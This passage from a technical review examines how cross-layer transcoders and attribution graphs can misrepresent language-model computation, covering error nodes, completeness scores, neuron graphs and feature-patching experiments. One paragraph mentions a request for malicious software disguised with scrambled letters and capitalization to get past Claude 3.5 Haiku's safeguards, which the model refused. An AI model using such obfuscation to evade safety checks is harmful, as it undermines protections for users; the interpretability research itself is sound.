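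The features therefore respond to more than one memorized text, so it is hard to justify a CLT that merges them into a feature for the MIT licence. But they didn't activate on nine of the 20 lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" is probably not an exact description of what activates them. With only 20 controls, the test can't rule out that the features respond to such prompts up to about 14% of the time.

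The steering result shows that the direction influences verb forms in Gemma 2, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction as an intermediate step here. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which graph is right. Gemma 2 may recall the licence through a shallow lookup table, in which case the CLT is faithful and the PLTs show an intermediate step that the model doesn't use. Or this CLT may have failed to learn one middle-layer feature, as any dictionary may, without having a general bias towards shortcuts.

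One case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers say they began the project because results that looked robust with per-layer transcoders often did not replicate with cross-layer transcoders, but they do not report how often this happened.

Better reconstruction of the model's behaviour would not necessarily show which transcoder describes its steps correctly either, because two replacement models can perform about equally well and still imply different steps. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares CLTs and PLTs in an image model, ViT-B/32. The model's performance was very similar whichever type replaced its MLPs. Both worked well when they replaced only late layers and did worse when they replaced all layers for every token.

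### Changes to training

The researchers think the most promising proposal is to add the decoder norms separately in the sparsity penalty, so that the penalty for $N$ equal writes is about $N$ times the penalty for one. Lindsey and colleagues used separate norms for their crosscoders in 2024. They noted that a joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and the total number of active features, so it is preferable when layer-specific features are not important. In circuit analysis, however, a layer-specific feature may be the intermediate step that the transcoder skips.

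Jakob Hansen tried separate norms while training CLTs for the Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. The trial was informal and did not test whether the circuits were faithful, but it is evidence against separate norms as a simple fix.

The form of the penalty, shown in the table above, may be one reason for the result. If the separate norms are added inside the tanh, the penalty on a strongly active feature is at most $\lambda$, however many layers it writes to. Applying the tanh to each write separately and adding the results would remove this advantage for features that write to many layers, since one feature with 16 writes would then be penalized as much as 16 features with one write each. But the penalty would then also stop favoring a single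 representation of a persistent concept, and getting such representations is a major reason to use a CLT.

Another option is to limit how many layers each feature can write to. A full CLT for an 80-layer model has 3,240 decoder matrices. Limiting each feature to five layers reduces that to about 400, so training would also need much less compute. Lindsey and colleagues tried local windows on crosscoders and found that the loss changed roughly in proportion to window size, with no size clearly the best compromise. They measured reconstruction and sparsity but not skipped steps. A window prevents long jumps, but a feature can still skip steps within the window. The Boolean network has only two layers, so even a two-layer window would allow its shortcut.

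Jacobian matching for CLTs would require a choice that does not arise with PLTs. One option is to compare how each layer's output depends on that layer's own input. In the Boolean network, $i$ depends on $e$, but a CLT with no active features at layer 1 has no such dependence, so the penalty would detect the missing step. However, it would also penalize every legitimate skip-layer write, because a write from an earlier feature never depends directly on the later layer's input.

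The alternative is to compare how each output depends on the input to the earlier layer, where the feature reads. This would allow skip-layer writes, but it could also miss the shortcut. For example, on the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, a small increase in $a$ raises $i$ by the same amount in the network and in the illustrative lookup feature, and the derivatives with respect to $b$, $c$ and $d$ also match.

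*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also discusses penalizing large differences in L0 between layers, although this could force a CLT to invent features for layers that do very little. Another idea is to reward features whose activations track those of real neurons at each layer. This would tie the CLT more closely to the model's internal states, but individual neurons may be a poor guide to the model's steps where it represents concepts in superposition.

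A different approach lets each feature depend on only a small, learned set of earlier features. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a blog post about an early-stage project, describes training CLTs and attention autoencoders together in this way on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with an extra loss term meant to keep the connections faithful to the original model. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections increased, and many of the connections looked interpretable. However, a large share of the features never activated, and the post does not treat the results as strong evidence for or against the method.

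The faithfulness term relies on an ordinary pass through the same dictionaries. The author expects this pass to stay close to the model because each dictionary has only one hidden layer and takes the model's real activations as input. Olah makes a similar argument about single steps, and skip-layer writes weaken both arguments in the same way. If the ordinary pass skips a step, matching that pass will not restore the step.

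Models with known features would allow a more direct comparison of these proposals. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer whose MLPs activate only a fixed number of neurons at once, so each output is a sparse combination of known vectors. Researchers can check whether a dictionary recovers those vectors, and in one set of tests, transcoders did so better than sparse autoencoders in every configuration. A CLT trained across several layers of such a model would have many more inputs than the Boolean network provides, and researchers could still check which layers' features it had skipped.

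## Error nodes and the paths they interrupt

When a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips a step, it still accounts for the later MLP's output. But the CLT often leaves part of an MLP's output unexplained, and the graph represents that part with an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so when influence in the underlying model passes through one, the graph doesn't show where it came from.

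### When the middle step is missing

In the A–B–C chain, the layer-2 MLP reads A, which has value 3, and writes B with value 2. C reads only B. Suppose the CLT has learned neither a feature for B nor a skip-layer write from A in B's direction. It then reconstructs the layer-2 output as zero, so all of B goes into the layer-2 error node. C has an edge of 2 from that error node and an edge of 0 from A, even though A caused B.

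The graph therefore depends on what the CLT learned, even though the underlying model is the same each time:

| What the CLT learned | Edge into C | A's influence on C in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A layer-2 feature for B | 2 from B | A path through B |
| A skip-layer write from A in B's direction | 2 from A | A direct edge |
| Neither | 2 from the layer-2 error node | None |

An error node hides A's mediated influence on C, whereas a skip-layer write makes such an influence look direct. Someone tracing back from C has to stop at the error node, and someone tracing forward from A would conclude that A has no effect on C.

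A CLT may also capture only part of B. If the A feature writes 1 in B's direction instead of 2, C receives 1 from A and 1 from the error node. If the A feature writes 3, the error is −1, and the direct edge of 3 exceeds A's true total effect of 2.

An error node shows the layer and token position of the MLP output that the transcoders failed to reconstruct. To find the causes of this error, researchers could take a gradient through the real MLP and use it to draw incoming edges. At A = 3, B rises by 1 for every unit of A, but below A = 1 the gradient is zero, so these edges would have the same weakness as the gradient estimates that transcoders were meant to replace.

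### Errors that stay constant

The local replacement model adds each error back as a constant, which is accurate only on the original prompt. If A falls from 3 to 1.5, B falls from 2 to 0.5 in the underlying model. The CLT still reconstructs none of B, so the true error also falls to 0.5. The local replacement model keeps the error at 2, so its predicted input to C is four times too large.

The table shows C's input for several values of A. The last three columns assume that A's skip-layer write captures none, half or all of B at A = 3.

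| Value of A | Underlying model | None of B captured | Half captured | All captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The more of B the error node contains, the less C responds to A. In this example, the CLT that absorbs the whole step into A best predicts the effect of changing A, even though its graph leaves out B.

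The error is a causal mediator that the calculation holds fixed. Adding up longer paths includes A's influence on C through other features, but not its influence through error nodes. The sum of all paths from A to C can therefore differ from A's total effect on C in the underlying model, even if every edge is correct for the local replacement model.

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that real errors vary systematically with the input. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict an SAE's error from the activation being reconstructed. On held-out data, the average $R^2$ across the error's coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The $R^2$ for the error's squared length ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. If the error depends on the activation, an intervention that changes the activation will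 probably change the error too.

These errors also seem to affect the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Marks and colleagues that removing residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted a circuit of SAE features. The size of the effect may differ for CLTs, because an SAE reconstructs its own input whereas a CLT predicts MLP outputs, but there is little reason to expect CLT errors to have no effect on behaviour.

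### An error can come from earlier layers

With a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the error at layer 12 is the part of that layer's MLP output that the layer-12 features fail to reconstruct. With a CLT, it is the part that the features at layer 12 and all earlier layers together fail to reconstruct.

A large error at layer 12 may mean that the CLT lacks a feature there, that a layer-3 feature writes too much to layer 12, or that small inaccuracies in many earlier features add up. When the A feature, which reads at layer 1, writes 3 where the true value of B is 2, it causes an error of −1 at layer 2. Researchers therefore can't assume that an error comes from the features of the layer where it appears, and adding features to that layer may not be the right fix.

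In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much a late layer can rely on earlier features. They trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base model, allowing 360 active features per token, to be divided among the layers during training. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active features each, while the last layer averaged 0.9. The researchers attribute this low count to earlier features partly reconstructing the outputs of the last layers.

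### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model's largest CLT, which has 10 million features and an L0 of 88. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, had a higher error of 21.7%, despite having three times as many features (30 million) and more of them active (an L0 of 235).

Averages over layers can hide where the errors are. Zhuo and colleagues measure the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the true MLP outputs. In a CLT that allows ten active features in every layer, this fraction was about 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK lowered it by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in those middle layers. If intermediate concepts such as "Texas" in the Dallas example tend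 to form there, errors are largest in the layers where a missing step would matter most.

The size of an error is also a poor predictor of its effect on a particular feature. Suppose the layer-2 output in the chain has length 10 and the CLT reconstructs everything except B, which has length 2 and is at right angles to the rest. The squared error is only 4% of the output's squared length ($2^2/10^2$), yet all of C's input comes from that error.

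Larger dictionaries reduce unexplained variance, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of features per layer from 8,192 to 32,768 and found that each doubling reduced it by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. The trend may not continue, since Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B that levels off at about 19% unexplained variance. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes they tested and may not apply to CLTs.

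Unusual inputs can make the problem much worse. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malicious software, written with scrambled letters and capitalization to get past the model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful. They note that the prompt is far from typical text, so a CLT is likely to predict the MLP outputs poorly.

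### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes instead of from nodes that a reader can interpret. Both use the normalized edge weights and influence scores defined earlier. Let $\beta_v$ be node $v$'s influence score on the output logit. Embeddings and error nodes together have an influence of 1 on the logit, and the replacement score is the embeddings' share:

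$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} \beta_e$$

It counts only paths that run from the prompt to the logit entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit. Let $f_v$ be the fraction of node $v$'s normalized incoming weight that does not come from error nodes. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v \beta_v f_v}{\sum_v \beta_v}$$

where the sum covers features and the logit, and the logit itself has weight 1. These formulas follow the version that Zhuo and colleagues give for a single target logit.

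The A–B–C chain shows why a high score doesn't prove that edges are direct. Suppose A gets all its input from an embedding and C supplies all the logit's input. If the CLT has a feature for B, the replacement and completeness scores are both 1. If it has neither that feature nor a skip-layer write, the replacement score is 0 because the only path to the logit starts at an error node. The completeness score is 0.5 because all of the logit's input is explained but none of C's is. Adding the skip-layer write raises both scores to 1, just as adding the feature for B would.

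Ameisen and colleagues list a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for a 10-million-feature CLT, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for PLTs of the same total size. Their table links each pair of scores to a single pruned example graph, apparently for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone". Shi and colleagues, however, treat the scores as general ones for unpruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also plot averages over 260 prompts. They describe the move from PLTs to CLTs as the biggest methodological improvement and say that adding features brings large but diminishing returns.

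In the example, the replacement score rises far more than the completeness score. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter paths have fewer opportunities to meet an error node. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The CLT's paths average 2.3 steps, so if 80% of every node's input came from non-error nodes, the share of influence that avoids errors would be $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the PLTs, with 78% and 3.7 steps, it would be $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both are close to the listed replacement scores.

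The close match may be partly luck, because the path lengths probably come from a different prompt. Still, the PLTs' 78% per step over the CLT's 2.3 steps gives about 0.56, so path length could account for most of the difference. The replacement score is therefore higher for a shorter path even when the CLT has left out a real step.

### What Cross-Layer TopK adds

Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts for four kinds of CLT, each with 32,768 features per layer. Despite its name, Per-Layer TopK is a CLT whose features write to later layers. It differs from Cross-Layer TopK only in allowing the same number of active features at every layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares its limit across all layers and a whole batch of tokens during training, and uses fixed thresholds afterwards. JumpReLU is the activation function Ameisen and colleagues use.

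| Kind of CLT | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the highest scores and the lowest error, and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction leads to more complete circuits. The other results fit that conclusion less well. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. That difference can't explain Cross-Layer BatchTopK, which matches Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with fewer active features and worse reconstruction.

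The three kinds that can shift active features between layers may benefit from shorter paths. Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs the last nine layers worse than Per-Layer TopK, and it moves features out of those layers. If early features account for more of the late layers' output, errors have fewer places to enter a path. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not compare path lengths and the differences in score are small. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those of Ameisen and colleagues, because the models and prompts differ.

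Neither score measures how often a graph is useful to a person. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues caution that unexplained variance, influence through error nodes and unsatisfying explanations are different quantities, so none can be converted into another.

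### Graphs made of neurons

A graph of the underlying model's own neurons needs no learned reconstruction, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, plus any constant bias. If one neuron in layer 2 computes B, a full neuron graph has a node for it, with an incoming edge from A and an outgoing edge to C. B therefore can't end up in an error node or be absorbed into an earlier feature.

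Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such graphs can be small enough to be useful. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to their subjects. To evaluate a circuit, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside it with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of that preference, and neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

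The researchers achieved this by using each neuron's activation inside the MLP instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which reduced circuit size about 100-fold, and by estimating each neuron's importance more accurately. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs only with neurons above an activation threshold, so that comparison may understate what neuron graphs can do. Their own benchmark, however, compares neurons with SAEs, not CLTs.

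Arora and colleagues also compared two kinds of edge among the 1,000 most important neurons. One measures effects that are direct in the stricter sense, with no MLP in between, and the other measures total effects. The direct edges produced better circuits, which retained over 80% of the model's preference with about 100,000 edges.

That is still far too many edges for a person to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including one for Texas, the intermediate step. They had also manually excluded 12 neurons from their circuits. Some labels were loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

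The selection leaves out many neurons with small effects, so a neuron graph can be incomplete too. But researchers can trace the inputs to each omitted neuron and restore it by lowering the selection threshold. They can't do this for an error node without training a better transcoder or examining the MLP by other means.

Neuron edges also involve an approximation that transcoder edges avoid. In Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. To divide the activation among its sources, Arora and colleagues hold part of the nonlinearity at its value on the prompt and halve the gradient through the multiplication. The contributions then add up to the activation, but they may not predict the effect of a large change.

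Neuron graphs don't require training a dictionary, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU for a 5-million-feature CLT on Gemma 2 9B. However, Arora and colleagues' code for building the graphs computes gradients one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

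## What an intervention on a feature can confirm

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its paths are only hypotheses about the underlying model. To test one, researchers multiply a feature's activation by a steering factor, put the changed writes into the underlying model, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, 0.5 halves its activation, and −1 reverses its sign. Because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, researchers must also choose which layers to change, which affects what the test can show.

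### How an effect gets counted twice

The simplest procedure would be to run the underlying model and add the change in the feature's output at every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this because it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the underlying model, the layer-3 output may depend on the layer-2 output. Changing layer 2 then also changes layer 3, and adding the feature's predicted change at layer 3 changes it again. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

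In the A–B–C chain, for example, A is 3, C reads only B = ReLU(A − 1) = 2, and the CLT reconstructs B with a skip-layer write from A instead of a separate feature. If a researcher sets A to 0, the layer-2 MLP already lowers B from 2 to 0. Adding the feature's predicted change of −2 then takes B to −2, so C's input falls by 4, twice A's true effect.

If the two layers computed the feature in parallel, adding both changes would be correct, because the later layer would not respond to the earlier one. But researchers usually don't know in advance which case applies.

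### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. At each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and replace the feature's original write with the changed one.
3. Clamp the MLP outputs in the range to these new values, then run the rest of the model. Later MLPs compute their outputs as usual, but the attention patterns keep their recorded values.

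Each write now counts only once, because no MLP inside the range can respond to the change. But the clamping also overwrites real responses. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change at layer 1 may affect a feature that reads at layer 3, but the outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 can't reflect this.

No single range of layers captures a feature's entire effect. If the range covered the whole model, every MLP output would be clamped and the experiment couldn't test how the model responds. Changing a single layer leaves more of the model free to respond, but it tests only part of an edge that sums writes to several layers.

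Iterative patching instead lets other features respond inside the range. After changing the feature, researchers recompute the CLT features that read at the next layer, use them to compute the next MLP output, and repeat this for each layer to the end of the range. They then insert the resulting residual stream into the underlying model. Inside the range, only the patched feature and the attention patterns stay fixed.

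Iterative patching includes knock-on effects, but only those that the replacement model predicts. Errors can also build up as it repeatedly encodes the residual stream into features and decodes it again. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better suited to testing edges because it limits indirect effects. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so two studies that both report "intervening on a feature" may have run different experiments.

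### Why direct edges almost always pass

Constrained patching is a weak test of a direct edge. Suppose the range covers every layer from the source feature $s$ up to the target feature $t$, and the steering factor is $M$. The target's preactivation then changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M - 1)\, A_{s \to t}$$

apart from any rescaling by the normalization denominators. This is what the graph predicts, because the experiment repeats the edge calculation. It changes the same decoder vectors, passes them through the same frozen attention patterns, and reads them with the same encoder vector. No MLP between source and target gets a chance to respond differently.

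Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input. If the range ends earlier, the MLPs between its end and the target can respond to the intervention, so the result may differ from the prediction.

In the A–B–C chain, suppose a researcher lowers A from 3 to 1.5. The edge from A to C has weight 2, so the graph predicts that C's input will fall to 1. Patching layers 1 and 2 gives 1, but only because the researcher wrote in the predicted layer-2 change by hand. Patching layer 1 alone lets the layer-2 MLP compute B from the new value of A, and C's input is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

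The table shows C's input under each procedure for three values of A:

| Procedure | A = 1.5 | A = 0 | A = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the edge | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Patching layers 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Patching layer 1 alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the change at both layers during the run | −0.5 | −2 | −4 |

Patching layer 1 alone is the only way to test whether the edge is direct, because only then can the result contradict the prediction. Iterative patching over both layers gives the same result as constrained patching, since this CLT has no layer-2 feature to recompute. Setting A to 0 doesn't test this either, because the edge then happens to predict the right value.

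Constrained patching is more informative when used to check effects further along a path. Suppose a graph shows "Dallas" features exciting "Texas" features, which excite "say Austin" features. Suppressing "Dallas" lowers "Texas" almost automatically, so the test is whether "say Austin" and the model's answer then change too.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives two reasons why effects beyond the patching range may not match the graph. Mechanisms that the graph misses may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect that the graph predicts may not exist in the underlying model. The paper treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because they are easy to interpret and avoid the problem of guaranteed effects. But part of an output change may come from the patched writes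 reaching the logit directly, so an output change alone doesn't show that an intermediate step took place.

### The acronym

In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the longer paths to "DAG" run from features for each word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These letter features feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG".

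Ameisen and colleagues grouped features with similar roles into supernodes and applied a steering factor of −1 to each supernode in turn. Suppressing a word's features lowered the features for its first letter. This is weak evidence because the graph has direct edges between the word features and the letter features. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered "say DA_". This effect would be indirect if the patching range ended before the letter features, but direct if it extended past them.

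A second experiment tests the longer path better. "Analytics" acts mostly through the features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and beyond. The MLPs in those layers can still respond to the change if the patching range ends before layer 13, but clamping blocks more of their response the further the range extends. Ameisen and colleagues therefore started the range at layer 1 and varied where it ended. They expected the effect on the logit to level off before layer 13 and shrink towards the last layer, and they attribute the decrease to the clamping.

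The sweep supports a mediated path, because the effect depends on whether the underlying model's late MLPs can respond. It doesn't show that the three groups of features correctly describe what those MLPs compute. Any effect that remains when the range reaches the end of the model is consistent with the direct edge, but constrained patching nearly guarantees such an effect.

### Adding 36 and 59

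Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature group. Ameisen and colleagues call the features in this group lookup table features because they match a pair of digits to the last digit of the sum. The lookup table features feed into features for sums ending in 5 and then into features for 95.

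When the researchers set the "_6" features to the negative of their original value, activity fell along the whole last-digit path but changed little on the size path. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing "_9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

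The results support a mediated path for the last digit, since the change spread through several groups of features to the output. They also support treating this path as separate from the one for size. They do not isolate a direct edge, because the lookup table features raise answers ending in 5 both directly and through the sum features. Suppressing the lookup table features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and either route could have contributed to that spread.

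There is also a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step. Suppose a feature simply adds a contribution from each number and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But its preactivations satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues argue that this constraint applies to the model as well as the CLT. It shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that the lookup table features are the ones the model uses.

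### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The companion paper's graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". "Texas" also raises the "Austin" logit directly, as do features that promote capitals in general. The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut. They conclude from the graph that two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning occur together.

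They first suppressed each group of features. When they set the "Dallas" features to −2 times their original activation, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of other states. Since "Dallas" has both a longer path and a direct edge to "say Austin", this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

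In a second experiment, they left the "Dallas" features alone and replaced "Texas". They set the "Texas" features to −2 times their original activation and added features taken from a similar prompt about another place. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Replacement for "Texas" | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
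| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is the strongest evidence for a mediated path among the three case studies. A change that only disrupted "Austin" would be unlikely to produce the matching capital five times. The later parts of the underlying model seem to find the capital of whatever place these features represent. Together with the suppression experiment, these results support the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

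The swaps do not confirm the shortcut. The "Dallas" features were still active and, according to the graph, still favoured "Austin", but the shortcut was not strong enough to preserve that answer. However, setting "Texas" to −2 removes its normal contribution and then subtracts twice that amount, so the swap provides little evidence of how much the shortcut contributes on the original prompt.

Researchers could isolate the shortcut by suppressing "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their original values. But if the "Dallas" features write to later layers, some of the remaining effect could still come from steps that the CLT has absorbed into those writes.

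### Groups of features

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse", partly because they usually change whole supernodes and check only whether the activity of other supernodes rises or falls. An effect on a supernode doesn't confirm every edge that contributes to it, because one edge may account for most of the change and others may work against it.

Grouping features is hard to avoid because CLTs often divide a concept among many of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Changing just one of a concept's features may therefore have little effect, even if the concept matters.

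The researchers group features by hand, and the boundaries between groups can be uncertain. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on mentions of landmarks in central Texas, so someone else might have put it with "Texas". In the companion paper, the researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so at least they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

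### Choosing the layer with the largest effect

For each supernode in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues report the patching range that suppresses the logit most. The reported effect is therefore the largest one they found for that group, and may overstate how much the group matters in general. Picking the largest of several results also favours ranges whose effects were large by chance.

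In the A–B–C chain, this rule can select the less informative test. With A at −3, patching layer 1 alone lowers C's input by 2, while patching both layers lowers it by 4. If C has enough other input to stay active, it passes the difference on to the logit, and the rule selects patching both layers, even though the effect on C is then guaranteed. Reporting the whole sweep, as in the "Analytics" experiment, avoids this problem and shows where the model's own response begins to affect the result.

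### Steering strength

CLT features can't have negative activations on their own, so a factor of −2 creates a state that never occurs naturally. In the chain, patching both layers with A at −3 gives B a value of −2, which the layer-2 MLP can't produce because its ReLU never outputs a negative value.

Ameisen and colleagues say that switching features off often changes the output little, so they use negative factors to get a clear effect. When they add features that were inactive on a prompt, they often use activations well above the usual level. They suspect they need such strengths because the features capture only part of the mechanism. In the acronym example, suppressing the single-feature group "say _A" had little effect on the logit at a factor of −1 but a visible effect at −5.

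Later layers may also counteract small changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a 2025 conference paper, finds that layers partly correct the previous layer's output, and offers this as a reason steering fails at low strength. If so, a strong intervention works partly by overpowering a correction that the attribution graph may not show.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain how unnatural states can mislead. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

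An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway may happen to produce the output the researchers expected. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with all three intervention methods they tested. They did not test CLT steering, though they cite the companion paper's use of steering factors up to 15 as likely to produce such states. They stress that unnatural states don't necessarily make a conclusion wrong.

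Controls can help rule out the possibility that strong steering is simply disrupting the model. In one of the companion paper's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet that ends in "rabbit", and features for that word are already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", intervening on one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the cause were general disruption, intervening at other tokens would probably have had some effect too.

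### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns in both the graph and their perturbation experiments, so an experiment's results can match the graph even when both leave out the same mechanism.

In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, activating the "correct answer" features on option C makes the model answer "C". But when the researchers freeze attention, the same intervention doesn't change the answer. A test with frozen attention would therefore suggest that these features have no influence on the choice, even though they can determine it.

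Letting attention patterns change during the intervention would better measure a feature's total effect, but it would test an edge less precisely, because a mismatch could come from the changed attention patterns and not from an error in the edge. Running the experiment both with attention patterns fixed and with them free to change would show how much of the effect depends on those changes.

### The replacement model and the original

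*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses the Dallas case to object more generally that a graph built from a replacement model first of all explains that model. The explanation applies to the underlying model only if the two work in the same way. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists studying one organism and drawing conclusions about another because the two seem similar.

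They also reply to the objection. The researchers take the features from the transcoder but measure the effects in the underlying model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answers "Sacramento". If the replacement model misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder.

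The reply works better for the Texas swaps, where the model could have given many other answers, than for direct edges. Šekrst and Geld say that the Dallas test would have refuted a wrong explanation, but a test can do so only if the underlying model can respond differently. In the A–B–C chain, patching layers 1 and 2 also measures C's input in the underlying model, yet it confirms an edge that leaves out B.

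## How well the graphs predict measured effects

In the case studies, researchers chose which features to change after reading the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests that did not depend on such choices. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature and measured the effect first on the output and then on other features. In the third test, they compared how the local replacement model and the underlying model respond to the same disturbance.

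### Effects on the output

Ameisen and colleagues measured a feature's effect on the output by switching the feature off with constrained patching, which clamps the MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers. They repeated this for different ranges and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature. KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

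A feature's influence score, which adds up paths of every length, predicted its measured effect best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. The comparison used logarithmic scales, so it measures whether features with more influence tend to have proportionally larger effects, not whether the score correctly predicts the size of the effect.

Adding longer paths improves the prediction, which would not happen if features acted on the output only directly. This suggests that the paths through other features correspond to something in the underlying model. But neither the KL divergence nor the influence score has a sign, so a graph could pass this test even if it showed a feature promoting a token that the feature suppresses.

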